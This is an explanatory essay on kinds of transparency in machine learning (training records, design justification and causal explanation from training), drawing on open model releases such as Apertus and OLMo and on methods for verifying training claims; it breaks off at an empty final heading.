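# Kinds of transparency in machine learning: how a model was trained, why it was designed that way, and how optimisation produced its behaviour

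## How a model is made, and three questions about it

Transparency in machine learning is openness about how a model works and how it came to be. A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to data, and only in small part on instructions that a programmer wrote. This makes openness harder to define than it is for ordinary software, where the developer can publish the source code and a competent reader can usually find the lines responsible for what the program does. The developer of a model can publish a record of the training, give reasons for the design, or try to explain how the training led to a particular behaviour. All three are called "transparency", so it is easy to assume that a developer who has supplied some of them has supplied the rest. The main question of the subject is whether that assumption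 holds, and answering it takes some knowledge of how a model is made.

### What people choose and what the optimiser sets

Most current models are neural networks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a neural network as a collection of small computing units that each take a list of input values, multiply them by numbers and produce a single output value. Those numbers are the weights, or parameters, and training consists of adjusting them.

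Before training begins, people collect and filter the training data. They choose an architecture, which is the structure of the network (how many layers of units it has, how wide they are and how they connect). The architecture fixes the set of functions that training can reach. They also choose an objective, the quantity that training will lower or raise, which is usually called the loss when it measures error. And they set the hyperparameters, which are settings that the weight updates don't change, such as the size of each update and the number of examples used to compute it. The number of layers is also a hyperparameter, so the term overlaps with architecture.

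Then the optimiser takes over, a program that runs some version of gradient descent. For every weight it computes how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The optimiser then moves each weight a short way against its slope:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L(w) for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, the hyperparameter that scales the step.

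The textbook's chapter *Logistic Regression* works through one such step for a model far smaller than any neural network in use, a classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive. The example review is positive and contains three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones. These two counts are the inputs. Each has a weight, and a third number, the bias, is added to the weighted sum whatever the input. The weights and bias all start at zero, so the sum is zero, which the model converts into a probability of 0.5 that the review is positive. The right answer is 1, so the error is −0.5. For this loss, the slope for each weight is the error times the matching input, which gives −1.5 and −1.0, and the slope for the bias is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new values are 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. On the same review, the model would now compute a sum of 0.7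 and a probability of about 0.67, which is closer to the right answer.

A person chose the two word counts, the loss and the learning rate, and training calculated the weight of 0.15 from those choices and the review. A learning rate of 1 would have produced 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 from the same review. One of the new weights is also plainly wrong. It makes the classifier treat negative words as mild evidence of praise, because the only review used in training so far was favourable but contained two of them. More training should correct this, since unfavourable reviews full of negative words would push that weight below zero.

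Real training repeats the step many thousands of times and averages the gradient over a batch of examples each time. The little classifier's loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent finds from any starting point, but a multi-layer network's loss can have several, and descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a low point that is not the lowest. The final weights can therefore depend on the initial weights, which in neural networks are small random numbers. The order of the examples is usually random as well, so the outcome depends partly on chance, in addition to the people and the optimiser. A number called the seed fixes these random draws.

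When a training run ends, someone has to decide whether to keep the result. The loss on the training data is a poor guide, because a flexible enough model can make it very low just by fitting those particular examples. Developers therefore hold some data back. *Hyperparameters and validation*, an HSF Training course page written for particle physicists, describes the usual division as about 80 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for a final test. Training adjusts the weights to fit the training data. The developer then checks the validation loss, changes a hyperparameter, trains again and keeps the better version. Nobody should look at the test data until these adjustments are over. The page compares the developer to a farmer, who decides on water and sun while the plant grows its own leaves and roots. It adds that a person who keeps adjusting settings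 to improve a score is also acting as a minimisation algorithm, "just a slow, low-dimensional one". A program can make these adjustments instead, though someone still has to specify what it should search.

Large language models go through the same procedure on a larger scale and in several stages. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training, which follows, into three stages. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model towards the chosen one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model work on problems with a clear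 right answer, such as mathematics, and strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Every stage has its own data, objective and hyperparameters, and each stage after the first starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

In November 2026 the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six language models along with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the work. The decisions for the largest model, set out below, give an idea of the proportions.

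| What has to be settled | What settles it | In the largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | People | 15.1 trillion tokens, with a large share from the web |
| Architecture | People | 61 layers, each working on lists of 6,144 numbers |
| Pretraining objective | People | Predict the next token |
| Hyperparameters | People, sometimes helped by a search program | Peak learning rate of 0.00014; 34 million tokens per step |
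| Weights | The optimiser | About 379 billion numbers, after 450,000 pretraining steps and the later stages |
| What to train next | People, guided by evaluation scores | A last round of fine-tuning aimed at weaknesses that testing had revealed |

The human entries in this table would fit on a page or two, while the finished weights take up 758 gigabytes. The last row also shows that people kept making decisions after training began. The team changed the data mix partway through pretraining. In post-training, it trained five separate versions of the model for different kinds of work, merged their weights into one model, and tested that model before choosing the material for the final round.

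### Three questions

Someone examining a finished model can ask what its developer did, why the developer did that instead of something else, and how those steps produced the model's behaviour. Each question defines a kind of transparency.

**Training documentation** is a record of what the developer did to make the model: the data, the steps, the objectives, the code and the computing power. Whether an entry is accurate and complete doesn't depend on whether anybody had a good reason for what it records. The K2-Horizon release is an unusually full example, with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of data and the logs of 58 training runs.

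**Design justification** consists of the reasons and evidence for choosing an architecture or setting over the alternatives, so it has to name at least one alternative. One example is the choice of batch size in the table, 34 million tokens per step. The K2 team first aimed for about twice that figure, close to what DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with a similar token budget, had used. It then trained small models of three widths at a scaled-down version of that target and at half of it. Halving the batch size lowered the final training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent. Validation loss fell by 1.1 per cent at one width and 0.4 per cent at another, and rose by 0.1 per cent at the third. The team halved the batch size for the large model. These results are real, if not overwhelming, evidence that a reader can weigh. A record that gave only the batch size would have been accurate but would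 have left this evidence out.

**Explanation from training** is a causal account of how optimisation on this data and objective led to a given behaviour. After one training step, the review classifier counts negative words slightly in a review's favour. This is fully explained by the arithmetic of the update and the single training example, which was a positive review containing two such words. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a more realistic case from work by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

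That explanation connects a fact about the data and the objective of predicting deaths to the model's behaviour. It would not have appeared in a list of the patient records used for training or in a defence of the type of model. It also drew on how doctors treat people with asthma, which training records ordinarily leave out.

Explaining a single output from its input, for instance by showing which words of a review raised its score, takes the finished weights as given. Explanation from training instead describes how the weights came to make the model behave this way.

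### Where the division comes from

In 2016, Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three levels of transparency. Simulatability means that a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in the model in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree represents all patients with blood pressure above a certain value. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but Lipton wrote that deep learning offers no such guarantee.

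No type of model is automatically transparent at these levels. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warned against reading too much into individual weights. For example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A person who wants to understand one part of the finished model may therefore need to know which inputs its designer chose before training.

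Only one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns training, and its scope is narrow. It is a property of a training method, which mathematicians can establish before anyone runs the method. A reader can know that linear regression converges to a unique answer without knowing which data a particular company used or why the resulting model undervalues certain applicants.

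The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has also shifted. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, restate Lipton's three levels but describe algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Their example is a classifier that finds the stored case most similar to the new one and copies its label. For neural networks, however, they mention difficulties with training, namely an elusive loss function and a training objective that can only be solved approximately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also follows Lipton's framework, but uses the term to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open. So "algorithmic transparency" may refer to how a model learned or how it computes an answer, and readers can't tell which from the term alone.

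*Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019), a survey of machine learning in the natural sciences, makes a division that is closer to the three questions. It defines an approach as transparent if the processes that extract parameters from training data and produce outputs "can be described and motivated by the approach designer". Describing a process is training documentation, and motivating it is design justification. A designer may do one without the other, as the survey's two worked examples show.

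They begin with kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two data points are, and a kernel method makes its prediction for a new point x by adding up similarities to the training points x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x)

Here k is the kernel and training finds the coefficients α. Roscher and colleagues assess this method for three kinds of transparency. It has *model transparency*, since the model is a sum that anyone can write down. Its *design transparency* is partial. The designer can typically justify the choice between a linear and a nonlinear kernel. But many people then use the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with straight-line distance, and it may be unclear why they chose that one. A chemist who replaced straight-line distance with a measure of how alike two molecules are would have a reason for the choice, which would make the design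 more transparent. The pure form of the method has *algorithmic transparency*, because the coefficients are the unique solution of a convex problem and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same ones. Shortcuts such as stopping early or approximating the matrices weaken algorithmic transparency.

The example also shows that the headings can overlap. In Gaussian process regression, a kernel method that also reports its own uncertainty, the fitting procedure can determine the kernel's settings along with everything else, by maximum likelihood. Design transparency then "goes over to" algorithmic transparency, in the survey's phrase, because the settings come from an optimisation rather than a designer's reasoning.

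The neural network is less transparent, though not in every respect. The model is transparent in their sense, because its structure and its input-output relation can be expressed mathematically. A layer chosen on the basis of domain knowledge is design transparent, but designers often choose the number of layers, their size and their nonlinearities by rule of thumb. The learning algorithm is easy to write down, but the learning rate and batch size also tend to come from heuristics. Because the loss has several local minima, a second run will usually not reproduce the solution of the first, so the particular solution is not fully transparent either.

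These forms of transparency only partly match the three questions, and model transparency fits least well. A written-out architecture is a useful part of training documentation, but it is a weak kind of openness. A network with 379 billion weights counts as transparent at the level of the model if its architecture is written out, even though no person could step through its calculations, as Lipton's standard for that level requires. Roscher and colleagues' view differs noticeably from Lipton's on this point, although they describe the two as closely related.

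Design transparency is nearly the same as design justification, but the two differ in what counts as a reason. Roscher and colleagues write for scientists and mostly have in mind reasons from domain knowledge, where the model reflects something the designer knows about molecules or climate. The K2 team chose its batch size of 34 million tokens by trying two values on small models and taking the one that did better, rather than from anything it knew about language. It is hard to tell whether the survey by Roscher and colleagues would accept this as a reason or class it as a heuristic, but it surely should count, since a sceptic can repeat the experiment.

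The survey's version of algorithmic transparency covers all three questions. Being able to write down the learning algorithm is documentation. Having reasons for the learning rate is justification, so the learning rate fits better with the number of layers than with the algorithm. The uniqueness and reproducibility of the solution come closest to explanation from training but don't amount to it. A developer who runs the same calculation twice and gets the same weights has shown that the procedure determines the result, but not why those weights make asthma look protective. The survey also says that transparency depends largely on the method and not on the specific data, though it acknowledges that the path to a particular solution does depend on the data. Explanation from training is almost entirely about that path, and the data is the largest item in training documentation.

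Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021) divide the subject differently, and PyKale's teaching material *Machine learning transparency* follows them. They distinguish system transparency, which is access to information about a system's operating logic, from process transparency, which is access to information about its design, development and deployment. This division between the finished system and its history is practical for a bank or a regulator. Documentation and justification both concern the history. The companion page, PyKale's *Process transparency*, lists summary statistics of the training data and the procedure for selecting a type of model among the things worth disclosing. An explanation from training doesn't clearly fit either category, because it is entirely about the connection between the history and the logic. *Process transparency* says that fully understanding a particular decision,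 such as the refusal of a loan, takes both kinds of information, but it doesn't say how to join them.

### What is withheld and what nobody knows

Roscher and colleagues ask whether a process's designer can describe and motivate it. A model might pass that test and still be opaque to everyone else. PyKale treats transparency as relative because a system that is transparent to a data scientist may not be transparent to a customer. When an answer is missing, it helps to ask what prevents people from getting it.

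In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or governments. The second is the lack of technical skill among the people affected, most of whom can't read code. The third is the complexity of machine learning itself, which optimises over a very large number of dimensions and so doesn't match the scale at which people reason.

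Secrecy mostly affects training documentation and design justification, which the developer has but withholds. In a textbook that teaches students how language models work, Jurafsky and Martin say they do not know the details of how closed, proprietary models are trained, so they describe the practice for open models instead. The motives for withholding are not always bad. PyKale mentions that publishing a fraud detection system's logic would help fraudsters evade it, that training data can contain personal information, and that developers have commercial interests. It adds that such reasons usually justify keeping particular facts from particular people. For example, a bank's reason for hiding its fraud model from customers does not justify hiding it from a regulator.

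A lack of skill calls for a different remedy, because the answer may already be public. *K2-Horizon* gives a formula relating the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training, but almost none of the people who will use the models can understand it. They need someone to explain it, and more disclosure would, if anything, make matters worse for them.

Complexity is the serious obstacle to explaining a model from its training. Even if a developer published everything and every reader were an expert, they could still be unable to say how the training data led to the model's final weights. This is called training opacity. A law requiring the developer to disclose that explanation would require something that does not exist yet, and the developer would probably produce a document that only resembles an explanation.

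Burrell's list was not made with design choices in mind, and it omits a situation that is common with them, in which there was never a reason for the choice. Klein, Seeger and Archambeau, three researchers at Amazon, write in *Hyperparameter Optimization* that there is no general way to choose hyperparameters, and that people often set them by trial and error or leave them at their default values. A model may have a learning rate of 0.001 only because that was the software's default. A developer who says so has been as open about the choice as anyone could be. The design is still not transparent by the standard of Roscher and colleagues, because nobody can motivate it, and the reader learns only that no one checked whether 0.001 was a sensible value.

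## Documenting how a model was trained

A training record may be a one-page summary or many terabytes of data, code and saved weights, but someone has to keep it during the work. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies. They point out that nobody can deduce a development process from the finished components, and that details not recorded at the time may be very difficult to recover. They also distinguish documentation from transparency, since a company can have a complete internal record and publish very little of it.

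### What a record contains

Apertus is a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It is a good running example because its developers published their mistakes along with their settings. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July 2026. Each version comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

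Training data needs the most description, and naming the sources is not enough. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, note that a developer who names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has not disclosed which pages it selected or how it processed them. Apertus 1.5 takes its multilingual web text from a public collection but uses only the tenth of the documents in each major language that a quality classifier rated highest. The record should therefore include the classifier and the examples used to train it. It should also include dates. The Apertus team removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even if the pages were crawled before the opt-out, so applying a later list of opt-outs would produce a different corpus.

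A record also has to give the order of the stages and the objective at each one. Apertus 1.5 started from the finished weights of the first version. It then learned to predict images, audio and text from separate examples of each. In the next stage the images came with captions and the audio with transcripts, and the model predicted only the text. A third stage used higher-quality data, and a fourth taught the model to handle longer documents. Post-training followed. Even "next-token prediction" would be an incomplete description of the objective, because Apertus uses a variant called the Goldfish loss:

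L(w) = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, P is the probability that the model with weights w gives it, and Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. |G| is the number of tokens that count. About one token in 50 is left out of the loss, which makes it harder for the model to memorise passages word for word.

Documenting the order in which a model reads its data takes more care than listing its hyperparameters and seeds. The Apertus 1.5 software computed this order from the full list of datasets. If anyone had changed the list during a stage, the order would have shifted, and the model would have skipped some documents and repeated others without warning. The team therefore froze the list before each stage began.

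Software versions belong in the record because they change during a run and can distort its results. The first Apertus runs used a software package with a bug that caused occasional crashes, and the engineers replaced it twice. In the second project, the program that converted checkpoints for testing dropped a setting without warning, so the converted models scored worse than the originals. Someone who had the scores but not the conversion program could have mistaken this for a problem with the training.

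A checkpoint that contains only the weights lets a reader run and test the model, but resuming the same training also requires the optimiser's internal state, such as its running averages of past gradients. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research language models, includes 386 full training states and the data order, so a reader can regenerate the data used at any step.

Documentation should explain what its compute figures include. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most of the calculation). They add that the GPU-hours figure is too low because it leaves out loading time, failures and downtime.

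Developers have the least incentive to publish their failed runs. Xu and colleagues threw away their first attempt at the opening stage of the 8-billion-parameter model. They had doubled the peak learning rate because that worked better in small experiments, but the advantage did not carry over to the real run. The training data was also incomplete. The corpus was scattered across team members' personal directories with no single list of its contents, so the launch scripts missed the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The loss on text eventually recovered but the test scores did not, and the team started again. A record of that run based on the team's plans would have listed data that was never used in it, so logs of what the software read are better evidence.

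People intervene in successful runs too. During the first Apertus project, the team doubled the batch size partway through and extended the training from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. When the 70-billion-parameter model's loss stopped being a valid number, probably because of a hardware fault, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and replayed the data. Later they tried a lower-precision number format that raised training speed by about 26 per cent, but the loss jumped after some 300 billion tokens and they rolled back again. The caption to their loss curves describes the pretraining as "without major loss spikes or rollbacks", which may be a fair summary of several months' work but doesn't tell the reader about either rollback.

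### Summary, recipe or rerun

A training record can be judged by what a reader can do with it. A summary lets someone judge whether a model suits a purpose, or notice that its data was mostly English. An engineer can use a recipe to train a similar model. A record that supports a rerun is much harder to produce, because it must let the reader repeat all or part of the original training and compare the result with the published weights.

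*Reversible Foundations* (2026) gives a recipe for training a model with 120 billion parameters. The developers released the weights, training code, configurations and a stage-by-stage cookbook, but users have to supply their own data. The logs and saved states that show how the team produced those weights are classed as internal evidence. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) covers much smaller models and gives readers three ways to rerun the work. They can recompute the reported statistics in minutes on an ordinary processor, start from the released checkpoints with a GPU, or retrain each model from the public corpus in 10 to 11 hours, plus a few hours of data preparation.

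Few people can rerun the training of a large model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Rerunning part of a training run can still be worthwhile, and they did this using the record of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They ran OLMo 2's data-loading program, saved the exact sequence of tokens it produced, and trained their own architecture on the first 20,000 steps of it. Their one-billion-parameter version reached OLMo 2's loss with 46 per cent fewer tokens. They could not have made such a close comparison with only a summary of OLMo 2's data.

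Documentation that lets others rerun a model's training may still summarise it poorly. Islam and Zaman checked 41 models or groups of models against 24 pretraining criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. All 14 in their open-source group released their training code and enough information to replicate the data. None of the 14 met the criterion for reporting which languages the data contained, and only three met the one for its subject domains. A reader could download several trillion tokens and count, but a published table would save them the work.

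### From datasheets to open training runs

The first standard formats were summaries. Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer set questions about why they assembled it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it should not be used for. Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed a short form covering a model's intended uses, training data and test results. Both formats are still in use, and the European OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, includes them among its criteria.

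In *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency*, Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2022) compare model cards to a car's user manual and argue that engineers also need a repair manual. They imagine a team that builds an image detector by reusing an existing training script. The script's image-resizing operation has a subtle flaw, and its default method of padding image edges creates blind spots for small objects. Even if a model card recorded both settings correctly, the next team could still repeat these problems.

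In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Engineers wrote it day by day during about two months of training on 992 GPUs. It showed hardware failures that led to at least 35 manual restarts, and occasions when the loss diverged and someone lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A finished paper would normally reduce such events to a sentence. The logbook showed how much a large run depended on people deciding what to do next, but nobody outside Meta could repeat the run because the company did not release the assembled training data.

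Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues released in 2023, was designed so that others could repeat its training. It consists of 16 models of different sizes, all trained on the same public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each. Ai2's first OLMo (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints per model, the complete training metrics, and tools that show which data was used at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls such releases "fully open", as opposed to open-weight releases, where the developer shares the finished weights but not the training data and code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a more recent fully open release, which includes checkpoints from six stages of training, the code and the data mixtures.

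### OLMo 3 and Apertus as records

The Olmo 3 release, from the end of 2025, is one of the fullest records of how a capable language model was trained. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in a base version and several post-trained versions. Ai2 released the intermediate checkpoints and the final model from each stage, along with the training logs and the code for pretraining, post-training, data processing, deduplication and evaluation.

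The data comes in two forms. A *pool* is the cleaned material, and a *mix* is the set of tokens that the team drew from the pool to train the model, including any repeats.

| Stage of OLMo 3 | Mix used in training | Pool it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | 9 trillion |
| Midtraining (mathematics, code, question answering) | 100 billion | 2 trillion |
| Long documents | 50 billion for the smaller model, 100 billion for the larger | 640 billion |

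The pools are unusual and valuable because they let readers see what data the team could have used but didn't. Ai2 also published a dataset for each post-training stage. For people with limited computing power, it provides samples of 150 billion tokens from the pretraining mix and 10 billion from the midtraining mix.

Ettinger and colleagues also give a calendar for the 32-billion-parameter model. It took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the model's reasoning version. They put the cost at $2.75 million, which covers only applying a finished recipe that the team had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 of the 56 days, including recovery from crashes. In post-training, the team tried four learning rates in parallel for the first stage, then lost days to an unstable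 cluster in the later ones. The team had planned the pretraining learning-rate schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, so the rate ended at 6.21 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is trivial, but someone who relied on the plan would get the final rate wrong.

Apertus 1.5 is almost as open but handles data differently. The developers publish a list of the training datasets with their versions and licences, along with the programs that prepare them, so readers can rebuild the corpus from public sources. When an automatic clean-up on the supercomputer deleted parts of the processed corpus in the middle of the project, the team could regenerate every dataset from its script. The images are harder to reproduce because some of the image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the team downloaded the pictures from the original sites. Anyone who repeats the download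 in a few years will get only the pictures that are still online.

The rest of the Apertus 1.5 release consists of the final models, base models and post-training checkpoints, the training and evaluation code, a fine-tuning dataset with 3.7 million text examples, and the preference data. Xu and colleagues count "open values" as part of openness, so they also publish the charter that guided the last stage of training for the 8-billion-parameter model.

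Even these records have gaps. OLMo 3 scored 17 out of 24 in Islam and Zaman's audit, where the highest score was 18. It lost credit for its account of compute use, despite the calendar. Islam and Zaman explain that some reports give GPU-hours or budgets without enough detail about the method or which stage they cover. An AI model did the audit's first round of coding, and Islam and Zaman then checked its work instead of scoring independently, so I would not read much into a difference of one point.

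Releases like these are rare among the models that most people use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Its introduction also praises the Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and training code, so either Apertus is not among the sixteen or Mozilla's test is stricter than the introduction suggests. The requirement comes from the Initiative's Open Source AI Definition of 2024, which asks for enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Beside the finding, however, Mozilla prints the ten points of the Initiative's older definition for software, none of which mentions training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The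 AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that users who lack the data and code may be unable to audit or secure a model fully, and inherit its developer's decisions as defaults.

### Why the same recipe can give different weights

"Substantially equivalent" is a sensible standard because a reader who reruns a large training job from a full record will usually not get the same weights. The simplest cause is a missing seed, which makes the new run start from different random numbers. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites evidence that changing only the order of the data can also substantially alter the final model. That order is hard to keep fixed. Near the end of the third pretraining stage of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, some of the smaller datasets ran out, and the mixture drifted from its target.

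Hardware arithmetic causes differences between training runs even when the seed, data and order all match. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps three significant digits, it rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. A GPU divides sums of thousands of terms among many small processors, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of chip, the software version, the number of GPUs and sometimes on which processor finishes first. These differences are tiny, but they grow because every training step starts from the weights left by the last one. The small models in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* also come out slightly different on different devices. Two such models may behave almost identically, but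 their weights will not match exactly.

### Checking a record

Most readers will never repeat the training themselves, so they have to trust the record. A developer could dishonestly omit a dataset it had no right to use, or carelessly make the Apertus team's mistake and never notice. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to check a training record without repeating the whole run.

The easiest way to support such documentation with evidence is a *cryptographic commitment*. Before training, the developer runs the data, code and seed through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprints. Finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the developer can keep the data secret but can't swap it later without being caught. However, the commitment only shows that the files existed when the fingerprints were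 published. The developer may have trained on other files instead, or as well.

To connect the files with the weights, someone has to repeat part of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the examples and hyperparameters that led from each checkpoint to the next. A checker loads one checkpoint, Wₜ, repeats the k steps, and obtains weights W′ₜ₊ₖ. The stretch passes if these are close enough to the developer's next checkpoint:

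distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ has to be large enough to allow for rounding differences between machines and small enough to exclude an unrelated run. The checker saves work by repeating only the stretches of training in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues intended the method for disputes over ownership. A thief who copied the final weights would have no training history to show, and they argued that faking one would take at least as much work as training the model.

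Forging a proof of training turned out to take much less computation than training the model. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues started from the finished weights and made up a series of earlier checkpoints. They then altered the training examples very slightly until a training step on them landed within the checker's tolerance of the next invented checkpoint. Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original proposal, replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). They found that the existing attacks either could not be reproduced or failed once the checker's settings changed, but they also presented new attacks that took less computation and worked across settings. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how optimisation works in deep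 learning.

A commitment made before training would stop a forger from altering the examples, but the forger might still choose among the committed ones. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), writing about requests to delete personal data, argued that a developer could find a different batch of examples with nearly the same gradient and so deny having used a particular person's record. Baluta and colleagues disputed this in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They took checkpoints that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable and proved that no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights. They also showed that the small errors the earlier method allowed grew into visible differences by the end of training. Each result seems right to me under its own definitions. The dispute is over how much error to allow, and checkers need to allow some only because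 machines round differently.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes another way to check a developer's claims about its training data. Models briefly overfit to the data they were just trained on, so a checkpoint should do slightly better on data from the preceding stretch of training than on data that comes later. If it doesn't, the developer probably did not train on the claimed data. The paper combines this memorisation test with a random seed that the developer commits to in advance and cannot choose freely. Together, its checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. The memorisation test can show that some of the listed data was not used, but it can't detect data that the developer left off the list, and a small secret addition may be enough to plant a behaviour.

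Other researchers have tried to eliminate the tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer train at higher precision than needed, round the intermediate results, and share some of the rounding decisions with the checker. Three types of GPU then produced identical weights for models of up to 117 million parameters. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove that it followed the training procedure without revealing the data or the weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built one that took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model is 7,000 times larger and took about 1.1 million pretraining steps. Even at 15 minutes each, proving those steps one after another would take about 31 years.

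For large models, this leaves spot checks as the practical option. The Apertus team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps so that it could recover from crashes. Late in the 70-billion-parameter run, 250 steps covered about 4.2 billion tokens. On the team's figures, repeating one such stretch would take roughly 1,700 GPU-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the full run, which a well-funded university group could manage. This would catch honest mistakes and crude lies, provided the developer had kept full training states and would share them. A determined forger might still evade the check. It would also miss abandoned runs, such as the first attempt at Apertus 1.5, because they are not part of the chain of checkpoints leading to the final model.

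### When the model changes after release

All these checks apply to one fixed set of weights, but developers often update models that are already in use. They may do this because conditions have changed since training, for example when a hospital replaces its records software or starts to serve a different population. The original record then accurately describes the old model rather than the one in use.

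Hatherley calls one result of this *update opacity*, which occurs when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. In his example, a diagnostic system gives a doctor one diagnosis for a patient and, after an update, a different one for another patient with the same symptoms and history. The newer diagnosis may be the wrong one, because adding training data can make a model worse overall or for some groups. Two hospitals that bought the same system can get conflicting diagnoses if each updates its copy on local data. The copies then need separate records, even if they share a product name. Updates also disrupt what users have learned about when to trust the system, and Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint performance of people and model dropped sharply after an update before it recovered.

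The record is harder to maintain when the model changes more often. Under what Hatherley calls conventional updating, someone retrains the model occasionally to fix a particular problem, and each update can have its own entry. A continuously updated system takes in new data all the time, so there may be no obvious time to write an entry. Hatherley considers reports that change along with the model, explanations that compare the old and new versions, and updates designed to stay compatible with users' expectations, and finds serious limitations in all of them. A changing report seems the minimum to me. The doctor could at least learn from it that the system was different on Tuesday, though it would not explain the second diagnosis.

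Records also get lost between releases. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive models and found 38 cases in which the later model no longer met a criterion that the earlier one had met, and 28 in which it met one that the earlier model had not. They counted old documentation towards a new model only if the developer said that it still applied. Readers have no other way of knowing whether it does. The report on Apertus 1.5, for example, would be badly incomplete without the earlier one, because most of its text model's knowledge comes from the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first version.

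### What a perfect record leaves unanswered

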